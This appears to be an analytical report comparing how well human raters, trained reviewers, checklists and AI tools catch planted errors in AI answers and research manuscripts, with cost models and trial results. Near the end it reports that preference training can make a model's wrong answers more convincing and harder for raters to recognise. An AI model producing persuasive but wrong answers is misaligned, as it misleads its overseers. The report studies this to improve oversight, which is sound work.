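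Qualifications predict little, but some reviewers consistently write better reviews than others. In the same collection of abstracts, Callaham and Waeckerle analyzed 2,220 reviews and found that, after adjusting for the manuscript and the editor, differences between reviewers accounted for 41% of the remaining variation in quality. Callaham and Tercier therefore advise journals to score the reviews people write. The equivalent for a developer is to give every candidate, including those with impressive degrees, a planted-error test.

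### What each caught error costs

Experts cost a lot more. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical adjudicators $130 an hour and their fact-checkers $30, while the students and medical experts they employed for the first pass earned upwards of $18. The cost of catching one error is

cost per error caught = cost of reading one answer / (prevalence × detection rate)

The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

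- A fifth of 1,000 answers contain one error each.
- Everyone spends six minutes on an answer. Non-experts earn $20 an hour and experts $130, so a reading costs $2 or $13.
- Non-experts catch 20% of errors, the earlier guess for errors of fact, and experts catch 44%, as in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Both wrongly object to 10% of correct answers.
- Raters miss errors and raise false alarms independently of one another.

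A single non-expert then costs 2 / (0.2 × 0.2) = $50 per error caught, and a single expert costs 13 / (0.2 × 0.44) ≈ $148. Even an expert who caught every error would cost $65 per error. A different prevalence would scale all three figures equally.

One non-expert still misses 160 of the 200 errors, so a fairer comparison uses enough non-experts to match the expert. Three are enough if an objection from any one of them counts. In the last row of the table, an expert then reads only the answers the three flagged. This expert is assumed to confirm 80% of the real errors in those answers, which is close to the adjudicators' rate before they read the comments, and to uphold 10% of the mistaken objections.

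| Arrangement | Total cost | Errors caught (of 200) | Correct answers rejected (of 800) | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | $2,000 | 40 | 80 | $50 |
| Three non-experts, any objection counts | $6,000 | 98 | 217 | $61 |
| One expert | $13,000 | 88 | 80 | $148 |
| Three non-experts, then an expert on flagged answers | $10,100 | 78 | 22 | $129 |

Three non-experts catch more errors than the expert for less than half the money, but they also reject 217 correct answers. If the developer has plenty of answers and can discard some, it doesn't need an expert. If correct answers are scarce or the labels will be used to measure accuracy, the mixed arrangement is better. It costs less than having an expert read everything and rejects far fewer correct answers, although it catches ten fewer errors.

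The number of correct answers rejected is the least certain figure in the last row, because two medical experts rarely agreed that a section was fine. If the expert upheld half of the mistaken objections, the mixed arrangement would reject 108 correct answers, more than the expert would reject alone.

#### When the mixed arrangement wins

The mixed arrangement is only slightly cheaper, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions remove the advantage. If each non-expert catches less than about 17% of errors, the screen misses so many that paying an expert to read everything costs less per error caught. Having the expert read everything is also cheaper if the expert needs less than about five minutes per answer while the non-experts need six. That is plausible for an expert who knows the facts and doesn't have to look them up, although Cecil and Freedman's results suggest that experts who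 skip the search miss more. If the expert caught 12% of errors, as their medical experts did, reading everything would cost $542 per error caught, and the mixed arrangement would be much cheaper.

Having non-experts flag errors for an expert to confirm is also less cost-effective when no non-expert can see some of the errors. Suppose that half of the errors are invisible to non-experts and that each non-expert catches 40% of the rest. The average detection rate is still 20%, but three non-experts together now flag 78 errors instead of 98, and the expert confirms 63 of them. The cost per error rises to $157, slightly more than for the expert alone.

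Some errors matter more than others, but the cost per error counts them all equally. Three people who have never canned anything would probably pass the bean answer, so the expert would never see it. For subjects where a missed error could injure someone, the developer can skip the screen and send every answer to a specialist.

For other subjects, a developer has to decide whether an expert should also read the answers that the screen passed. In the table's example, the screen passes 686 answers, 102 of which contain an error. An expert would catch about 45 more errors for $8,900, or roughly $200 each. The real cost per error would probably be higher, because errors that three people missed are likely to be harder for the expert too. The developer could first pay an expert $1,300 to check a random sample of 100 passed answers, which would give some idea of what the screen is missing.

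## Whether training and checklists help

Experts are expensive, so a developer may prefer to make its existing raters better at finding errors. Medical journals have tried to improve their reviewers' work with courses, mentors, checklists and reminders. In the largest trial, a short course raised the share of major errors that reviewers reported from about a quarter to a third. A checklist that required an answer to every question helped reviewers far more with finding missing information, but also produced more false alarms. Reminder emails made no measurable difference.

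### A short course for BMJ reviewers

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned their reviewers to three groups. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full day of training on what BMJ editors want from a review and how to assess a randomized trial. Another received a package based on the same material to work through at home, and the third got no training.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
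|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) | 92% |

On the second paper, both trained groups clearly did better than the untrained one. By the third, about six months later, the gaps had narrowed to about half an error and were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' earlier results and the number of comparisons. The untrained reviewers had caught up somewhat, perhaps because the third paper was easier, and the trained ones had not become worse.

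Some of the benefit may have lasted. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The margin of error for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90 errors. These figures appear to combine both trained groups' results on the third paper. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty and calls the improvement slight.

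After the workshop, however, 81% of participants who gave an opinion thought their reviews would improve, as did 82% of those who had received the package and reviewed the second paper.

Even the best result might not be enough to make preference labels penalize errors. Suppose a flawed answer wins 80% of comparisons when the rater misses its error and none when the rater catches it. Raising the detection rate from 24% to 35% would lower the flawed answer's win rate from 61% to 52%, so training on the labels would still slightly favor the error.

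The trial also can't show whether training caused more false alarms, because every paper deserved rejection. A reviewer who had only become harsher would have given the right verdict more often. But harshness alone wouldn't help anyone name a particular planted error, so the trained reviewers probably learned something.

### Mentors, feedback and videos

Other kinds of training have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomized trials at medical journals. Four of the 22 trials, with 616 reviewers, tested training, including workshops, advice from a senior reviewer and copies of the editor's rating of each review. On average, training did not improve review quality. Results varied widely between trials and many reviewers dropped out, so a modest benefit is still possible. Most of these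 trials also relied on editors' ratings of whole reviews, which could miss a small rise in the number of errors found.

Telling reviewers that other people would learn their names was one of the few changes that improved ratings. The improvement was small (0.14 standard deviations), and the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection fell by almost half. A developer who makes raters more accountable might therefore get more careful explanations but also more lenient verdicts.

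Reading many faulty texts with a teacher seems a more promising way to learn. Wong and colleagues tried this with 78 trainee neurologists, who were to review five manuscripts with ten planted errors each. Half were assigned a mentor, who was supposed to discuss each review with them and explain the points that the errors illustrated. They measured the trainees' knowledge of statistics and research methods before and after, and the quality of their reviews.

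Scores on the knowledge test fell by 8.5 percentage points among trainees with a mentor and 13.9 among those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The later test used new questions, which may have been harder. Review quality didn't differ significantly either. Yet the mentored trainees gave the program a higher rating for improving their understanding of research methods, 3.69 out of 5 compared with 2.61 for the others. Only 21 of the 78 trainees completed all five reviews, mostly for lack of time, so this was a weak test of mentoring. It is better evidence that people judge poorly whether they have learned something.

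Short training can make scoring more consistent. In an experiment reported in *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), 75 public health professors scored descriptions of grant proposals. Those who watched a short training video used the rating scale more accurately and agreed with each other more. But learning what a score of 3 means is much easier than learning to notice a false statement. Even if this kind of training raises agreement among a developer's raters, they may still miss the same errors as before.

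To find out whether a course improves detection, a developer can randomly assign raters to take it or not, then give both groups the same planted-error test, including clean copies. The untrained group is needed because raters can improve without training. In the BMJ trial, untrained reviewers found 27% more errors in the third paper than in the second, which would have looked like a training effect if there had been no comparison group. The test also has to be large. With 200 separate planted errors per group and detection rates of 30% and 40%, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 percentage points, so a 10-point gain would be barely distinguishable from chance.

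### A checklist that requires an answer

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) compared beginners who had a checklist with the usual review process. Its 119 participants, mostly physicians, had never reviewed a report of a randomized trial. Each completed an online training module and then used a tool called COBPeer to check one real manuscript.

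The tool covers eight items from CONSORT, the standard list of what a trial report must contain. They include how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. The tool lists the details required for each item, and the user marks each detail as reported or not. If any detail is missing, the item is incomplete. The user also checks whether the authors switched their *primary outcome*, the main result a trial is designed to measure, by comparing the manuscript with the trial's entry in a public register.

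For comparison, the researchers checked the reviews that journals had already received for the same manuscripts. An item counted as caught if any reviewer had complained about it. Pairs of specialists in assessing trials decided which items were inadequate.

In medical research, the detection rate is called *sensitivity*. *Specificity* is the share of correct items that a reader passes, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity.

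| Problem | Who checked | Sensitivity | Specificity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Beginners with the checklist | 86% | 61% | 39% |
| Missing information | Journals' usual reviewers | 20% | 77% | 23% |
| Switched outcome | Beginners with the checklist | 61% | 77% | 23% |
| Switched outcome | Journals' usual reviewers | 11% | 98% | 2% |

The beginners caught far more problems and raised more false alarms, but they weren't just readier to object. Across all nine questions, they flagged 55% of the items, including 84% of the inadequate ones and 37% of the adequate ones. Had they picked items at random, they would have flagged about 55% of each group.

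The usual reviewers' complaints were almost useless for locating these problems. Of the 211 items they complained about, 38% were inadequate, compared with 39% of all items. When the beginners flagged an item, they were right 59% of the time. Of the items the beginners passed, 86% were adequate, compared with 60% of those the usual reviewers passed.

The comparison favors the beginners in some ways. They were trained for this one task and prompted on every item, whereas the usual reviewers had a whole manuscript to assess and nobody had specifically asked them about these items. But each manuscript had an average of 2.5 usual reviewers and only one beginner using the checklist. The study can't separate the effects of the checklist, the training and having only one thing to do, though a developer could give raters all three.

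#### Where the false alarms came from

The false alarms were concentrated in a few items. For trial registration, where raters only had to check whether the report gave the details, beginners caught 89% of the problems and wrongly flagged only 5% of adequate reports. For harms, they caught 97% of the problems but also flagged 44 of the 48 manuscripts that had reported harms adequately. Because nearly every manuscript was flagged on that item, a flag did little to distinguish inadequate reporting from adequate reporting.

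The strict scoring rule probably contributed. The specialists called an item incomplete only if the gap would hinder their work, while under the tool's rule, one missing detail made an item incomplete. Small mistakes also add up under this rule. If a user wrongly marks each detail as missing 10% of the time, an item with five details is wrongly flagged 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time.

In the training module's practice exercises, all answers about registration were correct, compared with only 41% of those about harms and 32% of those about participant flow (how many patients entered the trial, received treatment and dropped out). Harms and participant flow later produced the most false alarms. A developer can use practice scores to find confusing questions and rewrite them before raters use the checklist on real answers.

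### Reminders and dedicated checkers

Sending people a list takes much less effort than making them fill one in, but it doesn't seem to work. In two randomized trials, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023, *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*) sent some reviewers an extra email that listed the ten most important and poorly reported items, briefly explained each one and asked reviewers to check them. Among 243 published trial reports, those whose reviewers got the email adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% for the rest. Among 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could be due to chance.

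Even giving reviewers the relevant facts made no clear difference. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues worked with 13 journals to send reviewers a sheet showing each trial's registered primary outcome. The published outcome matched a properly registered one in 27 of 68 papers (40%) with the sheet and 40 of 105 (38%) without it. But nobody required the reviewers to record whether the registered outcome matched the one in the manuscript.

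These trials assessed only published articles, so reviewers may have raised problems that authors ignored. Speich and colleagues mention this possibility and also suggest that busy, unpaid reviewers may not want another task. Some reviewers may also have missed the email.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, got a better result by having one doctoral student who knew CONSORT well check eight items in each of 12 manuscripts and send the authors specific requests. After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported 7.01 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.68 for 12 manuscripts that went through ordinary review. The experiment was small, but it suggests that authors respond when someone tells them exactly what is missing. So the reminders probably failed at least partly because reviewers didn't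 do the checking.

The student had a background in statistics and didn't need to be an expert on each manuscript's medical subject. Each manuscript took him an average of 87 minutes, or about 11 minutes per item.

Bruce and colleagues found a similar contrast in two trials at a Spanish medical journal. Having reviewers use a reporting checklist had no clear effect on the final manuscripts, but adding a reviewer to check the statistics improved their quality by 0.58 standard deviations. For AI answers, giving one rater the sole job of checking facts may therefore work better than adding a line about accuracy to everyone's instructions.

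### Why a checklist finds missing items more easily than false ones

With a checklist, raters know what to look for, so someone who has never heard of botulism can still answer "Does the response tell the reader to use a pressure canner?" by looking for those words.

A false statement, however, can satisfy a checklist item. If the rater has to check whether the bean answer gives the date of Appert's publication, they will see 1850 and tick the box. Whoever writes the checklist could include the correct date, 1810, but would have to predict which facts the AI might get wrong. That is feasible for a fixed set of test questions or for dangerous subjects that come up often, but not for everything people ask a chatbot. With a general prompt such as "Are all the dates correct?", the rater still has to decide which dates to doubt.

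A switched outcome is closer to a false statement than to an omission. The manuscript names a primary outcome that may look normal, and only the register shows that it has changed. With the same tool and training, beginners caught 61% of these problems, compared with 86% of missing information. Only 36 manuscripts had a switched outcome, so the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 77%, but this is still far above the 11% for ordinary review. The tool showed users where to find the right answer and made them compare it with the text. A checklist for factual accuracy would have to do the same for every claim.

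### Checking an answer claim by claim

Such a checklist has three steps. The rater splits the answer into claims, finds a source for each one, and records a verdict together with the source. Applied to part of the bean answer, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Source to consult | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave an inch of space at the top of the jar | Official canning instructions | Accurate |
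| Close the jars and heat them | Official canning instructions | Incomplete: the beans need a pressure canner |
| Appert was a French confectioner | An encyclopedia | Accurate |
| Appert published the method in 1850 | An encyclopedia | Wrong: 1810 |

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had people judge whole sentences, because splitting sentences into smaller claims can introduce mistakes. They counted a sentence as wrong if any part of it was wrong. But a rater who confirms that Appert was a confectioner may then pass the sentence without checking the date it gives. Putting the two claims in separate rows makes it harder to skip one.

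The meaning of a rater's verdict depends on which sources the rater checks. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators checked 100 claims from AI-written reports against the sources those reports cited, and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80). Their task was relatively narrow, because they only had to see whether the cited document contained the claim. Huang and colleagues object that the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that many claims have no citation at all. Raters therefore have to look beyond the cited source to judge whether a claim is true.

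Raters also need a way to record that they couldn't settle a claim. Jain and colleagues gave their online fact-checkers five options (accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, and not in need of a source), then counted every answer except "accurate" as inaccurate. That suits some purposes, but a developer who did the same would penalize true statements that a rater had failed to find online.

Keeping these verdicts separate matters because false alarms accumulate over a long answer. Suppose an answer makes ten correct claims and a rater has a 10% chance of wrongly marking each one as an error. If one mark is enough to reject the answer, the rater will reject it 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. To reject such answers only 10% of the time, the rater could wrongly mark only about 1% of the claims. One remedy is to mark a claim as wrong only when a source contradicts it, and to have a second person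 check that source.

Claim-by-claim checking can still miss omissions, but looking up sources helps raters notice them. A rater who opens official canning instructions to check a claim about leaving an inch of space in the jar will probably also read about the pressure canner, which the answer left out. The form should therefore ask whether the source contains anything important that the answer omits.

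#### How accurate people are

Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check long AI-written research reports, claim by claim, on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four out of five of these contained a planted error. The specialists knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%.

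The mix of true and false claims makes it possible to estimate the detection rate. If a verdict counted as correct whenever it separated a supported claim from an unsupported one,

0.608 = 0.8 × d + 0.2 × (1 − f)

d would be 51% if there were no false alarms, and 76% if the specialists had wrongly rejected every true claim. Even 51% is higher than the 12% to 44% for experts in the experiments on medical answers, AI-drafted replies and teaching videos. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole improvement to the method, but judging one claim at a time probably helps, though it evidently doesn't make people reliable on specialist subjects.

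Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided who was right. This was possible because each verdict had a recorded source and reason, so the specialists could compare the old evidence with the new.

#### How long it takes

People need a few minutes to check each everyday claim. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) planned on two to three minutes per claim for crowd workers who were given supporting documents. Jain and colleagues' workers, who had to search for themselves, took about 2.4 minutes per sentence. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of fact-checking tools on data-driven articles and reached an average of six verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, including the time spent reading and choosing what to check. Huang and colleagues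 say that verifying a single specialist claim can take hours, and a research report may contain hundreds of claims.

The earlier cost comparison assumed that a non-expert on $20 an hour reads an answer in six minutes, for $2. If the answer makes ten claims and each takes 2.5 minutes to check, the cost rises to about $8.33. With errors in a fifth of answers, the cost per error caught depends on the detection rate:

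| Detection rate with claim-by-claim checking | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|
| 30% | $139 |
| 50% | $83 |
| 70% | $60 |

Three quick readings by different non-experts cost $61 per error, if an objection from any of them counts. Claim-by-claim checking would have to catch about 68% of errors to match that. But the $61 figure applies only if every error is visible to at least one of the three raters. If half of the errors are invisible to all three, the quick readings cost about $77 per error, and claim-by-claim checking needs to catch only about 54%. Claim-by-claim checking has the greatest advantage for errors like the wrong date, which a non-expert could look up but would have no reason to question.

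A developer can reduce raters' work by having them check only some claims. Huang and colleagues selected the claims that seemed most important and most likely to be wrong. For the bean answer, a rater who checked the canning instructions and skipped the history would find the error that could make someone ill but miss the minor one. Raters can miss errors in claims that aren't selected, so a planted-error test should include some errors in claims that look too ordinary to select.

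## Whether AI tools help raters find errors

Checking one claim takes a person a few minutes, while an AI tool can read a whole answer in seconds and flag the doubtful parts. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best AI systems caught between 39% and 81% of planted errors on their own. People with these tools usually did better than people without them, but some kinds of help made them do worse when the AI was wrong.

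### What AI systems catch alone

Most planted-error tests of AI use research papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is deliberately hard. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages in machine learning papers so that each rewrite undermined one of the paper's main claims. The model that had planted an error then tried to find it in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded any error it found or judged too easy. This left only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's.

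Five models then searched the 713 faulty papers and named up to ten suspicious passages in each. GPT-5 did best. Its full list included the planted error 39.1% of the time, and its first three passages included it 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with the planted error on its full list 19.8% of the time. The rates would presumably be higher for ordinary errors, because a strong model had already missed each planted error once.

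In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71, more than any other system, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results they liked.

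#### Which errors AI systems miss

Zubeldia and colleagues compared twelve AI reviewers on 30 papers from astrophysics and machine learning. The two best overall were GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from several companies and must look up the papers that a manuscript cites.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
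|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General (such as contradictions) | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

The citation errors are most like the wrong date in the bean answer, because a reader can catch them only by knowing or looking up what the cited paper says. GPT-5.5 missed most of them in astrophysics, just as human raters miss more factual errors than errors they can find from the text alone. It did much better in machine learning, probably because it had more knowledge of that field's literature.

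Access to sources made no difference unless the system had to use them. Another system, Claude Code, could download cited papers but never did so in the astrophysics test, where it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Access to a search engine likewise makes no difference for human raters unless they have to use it.

The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, so they weren't finding only the blatant ones. They may still be better at finding major errors than minor ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and found that AI reviewers caught fewer of those further from a paper's main claims. Some of the contradictions may have been too easy, though, because people who read 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

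How many errors an AI tool catches depends heavily on the model and its instructions. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. The two older open-weight models that Alharbi tested caught only 12.1% of errors with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so current systems probably catch more.

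#### How often they object to something correct

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other 441 comments were false alarms, and some may have identified real problems that nobody planted. A person using the tool would have to read all of them to find out.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked the objections that AI reviewers raised to papers without planted errors. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made 69 objections to the 15 machine learning papers, and nine of these (13%) were clearly false. Many of the objections were valid, so the papers did contain errors, and the 13% can't be read as the false-alarm rate f. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematical objections to the machine learning papers were false.

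False alarms can change which tool looks best. In *SciReview*, experts planted conceptual errors in research write-ups, and GPT-5.4 found an average of 62% of them. When the researchers gave no credit for any attempt with a false alarm, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

A high detection rate can be misleading. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90% of false news headlines in an older experiment, but it identified only 15% of true headlines as true. It called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 65%.

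#### AI and people on the same texts

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarizes an experiment in which GPT-4 and doctors checked the same radiology reports for planted errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest person took 25 seconds.

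*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI model Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 reports containing real errors made by doctors. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while the radiologists managed between 45% and 67%. The radiologists may have noticed more, because an error they put in the wrong category counted as a miss. Every report in this comparison contained an error, so it could not measure false alarms. In the full set of 95,582 reports, of which 4.6% had errors, 90% of the reports Qwen3 flagged were faulty.

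Qwen3 also found 96% of the omissions in the full set, although every system in Litvak's test had failed on omissions. These reports have two parts, the findings and the conclusion, and an omission meant that something in one part was missing from the other, so a system could find it by comparing the two. Such a comparison wouldn't reveal the missing pressure canner, because no other part of the bean answer mentions it.

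### What people catch with help

OpenAI ran two early experiments on whether AI helps people find errors. In one, Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people summaries with AI-written critiques. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). With a gain of that size, a rater who normally catches 30% of errors would catch 45%.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, using bugs that people had planted. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than CriticGPT by itself, as Jain and colleagues note. A developer therefore has to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, because if the pair is more accurate than the person but no more accurate than the AI, the person adds nothing to accuracy.

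#### Fact-checking Gemini's answers

Jain and colleagues used their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for all three comparisons. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict, and they ran it 50 times on each sentence. The most common verdict became the sentence's label, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the fact-checker's confidence.

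| Who labels the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI if its confidence is above 62%, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
| The same, but the people see evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

The AI was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge only those sentences and the AI judge the rest was more accurate than relying on either alone.

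The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only one improved accuracy significantly. It showed people the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people did about as well with the help (64.0%) as without it (61.5%).

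Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out. Showing one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt.

Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, because many of the people shown the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the combination of AI and more practiced workers reached 90.3% when the workers had no help. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that helps new raters may therefore reduce the accuracy of experienced ones.

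#### Other trials

Highlighting suspicious sentences also helped in an experiment reported in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people read AI answers about fictional companies, which they could check against the source documents, and took a short quiz on each answer. Many of the answers contained a statement that the sources contradicted or did not support.

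Without highlights, people answered 78.1% of the quiz questions correctly. Highlighting suspicious sentences in one color raised this to 84.4%, and using separate colors for contradictions and unsupported statements raised it to 87.5%. People still got one question in eight wrong with separate colors, even though the highlights were unusually accurate, marking all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. The quiz measured whether people ended up with the right facts, not whether they would have reported the errors.

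*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar gain in legal work. Reviewers checked whether court filings met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and cut their review time by 24% to 34%. Reviewers showed no sign of missing more problems when they used the assistant.

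In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers with known errors using the full source document, a few passages retrieved from it, or an AI explanation of whether the source supported the answer. Those who saw the passages were faster than those with the full document and about as accurate. Those who saw the explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, particularly with long answers.

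These results agree with Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helps more reliably than a verdict does. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' specialists became far more accurate when AI agents challenged their verdicts with evidence. The re-check of summary labels, in which people judged errors that an AI had proposed, also fits these results.

### How help can fail

Three numbers determine the share of errors a person catches with a tool: the share the tool flags (t), the share of correct flags the person accepts (a), and the share of the remaining errors the person finds unaided (r).

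detection rate with help = t × a + (1 − t) × r

Suppose a tool flags 70% of errors, and raters accept 90% of the correct flags and find 30% of the errors the tool misses. They catch 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of all errors. If the tool makes them less careful, so that they find only 10% of the errors it misses, they catch 66%. That is still more than twice the 30% they would catch alone, but less than the 70% that the tool flags.

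A person with the tool catches more errors than the tool alone only if

r > t(1 − a) / (1 − t)

To make up for the correct flags they reject, the person in this case has to find at least 23% of the errors the tool missed. If the tool flagged 90% of errors, they would have to find 90% of the remaining 10%. As tools improve, rejecting correct flags becomes a bigger problem than failing to find the errors the tool missed.

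False alarms complicate the picture. The next table makes these assumptions:

- A fifth of 1,000 answers contain an error.
- The tool flags 70% of the faulty answers and 10% of the correct ones.
- Raters accept 90% of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones.
- An alert rater also objects to 30% of the faulty answers that the tool passed and 10% of the correct ones. A relaxed rater does so a third as often.

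| Arrangement | Errors caught (of 200) | Correct answers rejected (of 800) | Correct labels (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 60 | 80 | 780 |
| Tool alone | 140 | 80 | 860 |
| Tool and alert rater | 144 | 112 | 832 |
| Tool and relaxed rater | 132 | 64 | 868 |
| Tool and rater who judges only the flags | 126 | 40 | 886 |

The alert rater catches the most errors but gives fewer correct labels than the tool alone. Of the 780 answers that the tool passed, 60 contain an error. By searching all 780, the rater finds 18 of these errors but wrongly rejects 72 correct answers. The rater should judge only the answers the tool flagged if the aim is accurate labels, but searching the rest may be worth the false alarms if a missed error could hurt someone.

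#### When the tool is wrong

Raters may accept a tool's wrong flag or its approval of a false statement. The radiologists who saw wrong suggestions and the physicians who sent faulty AI drafts made this kind of mistake. The teachers in Dong and colleagues' experiment did not disagree with 56% of an AI judge's wrong scores, so the table assumes that raters accept half of the wrong flags.

In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the answers. People got 78.6% of the questions right when the labels were wrong and 90.0% when they were right. They had scored 78.1% without any highlights, so the wrong labels didn't clearly make them less accurate than having no highlights. This comparison is rough, because the final round used different answers and people had had more practice by then.

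Telling people that the tool makes mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Kamei and colleagues told participants that highlights were only cues, and Jain and colleagues warned in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of this situation and concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people judging an AI they know is usually right.

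#### When the tool flags nothing

A rater may assume that the tool has checked and approved any sentence it doesn't flag. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Kamei's participants opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw colored highlights, but 9 times when the display also explained each highlight. Some said that the explanations let them answer immediately. The drop could be due to chance, but we would expect it if people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking.

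*Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that in earlier studies few people looked at the evidence behind an AI's answer, even when links were provided. The default judgments trial is more encouraging because reviewers worked faster, apparently without missing more.

One precaution is to have raters record their own verdict before they see any flags. *Beyond AI advice* argues for a stricter version, in which the person and the AI judge separately and someone combines the two judgments afterwards. This keeps the flags from making raters less careful, but it also means the flags can't help them find errors.

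#### When the explanation is convincing

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) tested whether an AI's explanations help people recognize its wrong answers. Nineteen students judged answers to competition-style math problems, some with the AI's worked solution and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time without the solution and 80.9% with it. With only 152 judgments of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the solutions evidently didn't help much.

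The accuracy of AI raters that had to answer immediately rose much more, from 55.0% to 84.8%, when they saw the solutions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when they contain information the rater doesn't already have. Non-experts might therefore benefit more from explanations, but they are also less able than the students, who could at least check the mathematics themselves, to tell when an explanation is false.

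The rest of the evidence in *Justified or Just Convincing?* comes from AI raters and suggests that training on preferences can make wrong answers harder to recognize. AI raters missed some of one small model's wrong answers when they saw no explanation. With the explanation, they caught 72% of these before the model's preference training and 60% afterwards. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with human evaluators.

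The AI raters did better when a stronger model checked each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised a balanced measure of accuracy by 2.6 to 8.6 percentage points. Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more orderly style didn't reliably help. An explanation from the model that wrote the answer mostly repeats what that model already got right or wrong, while a check by another model can add new information.

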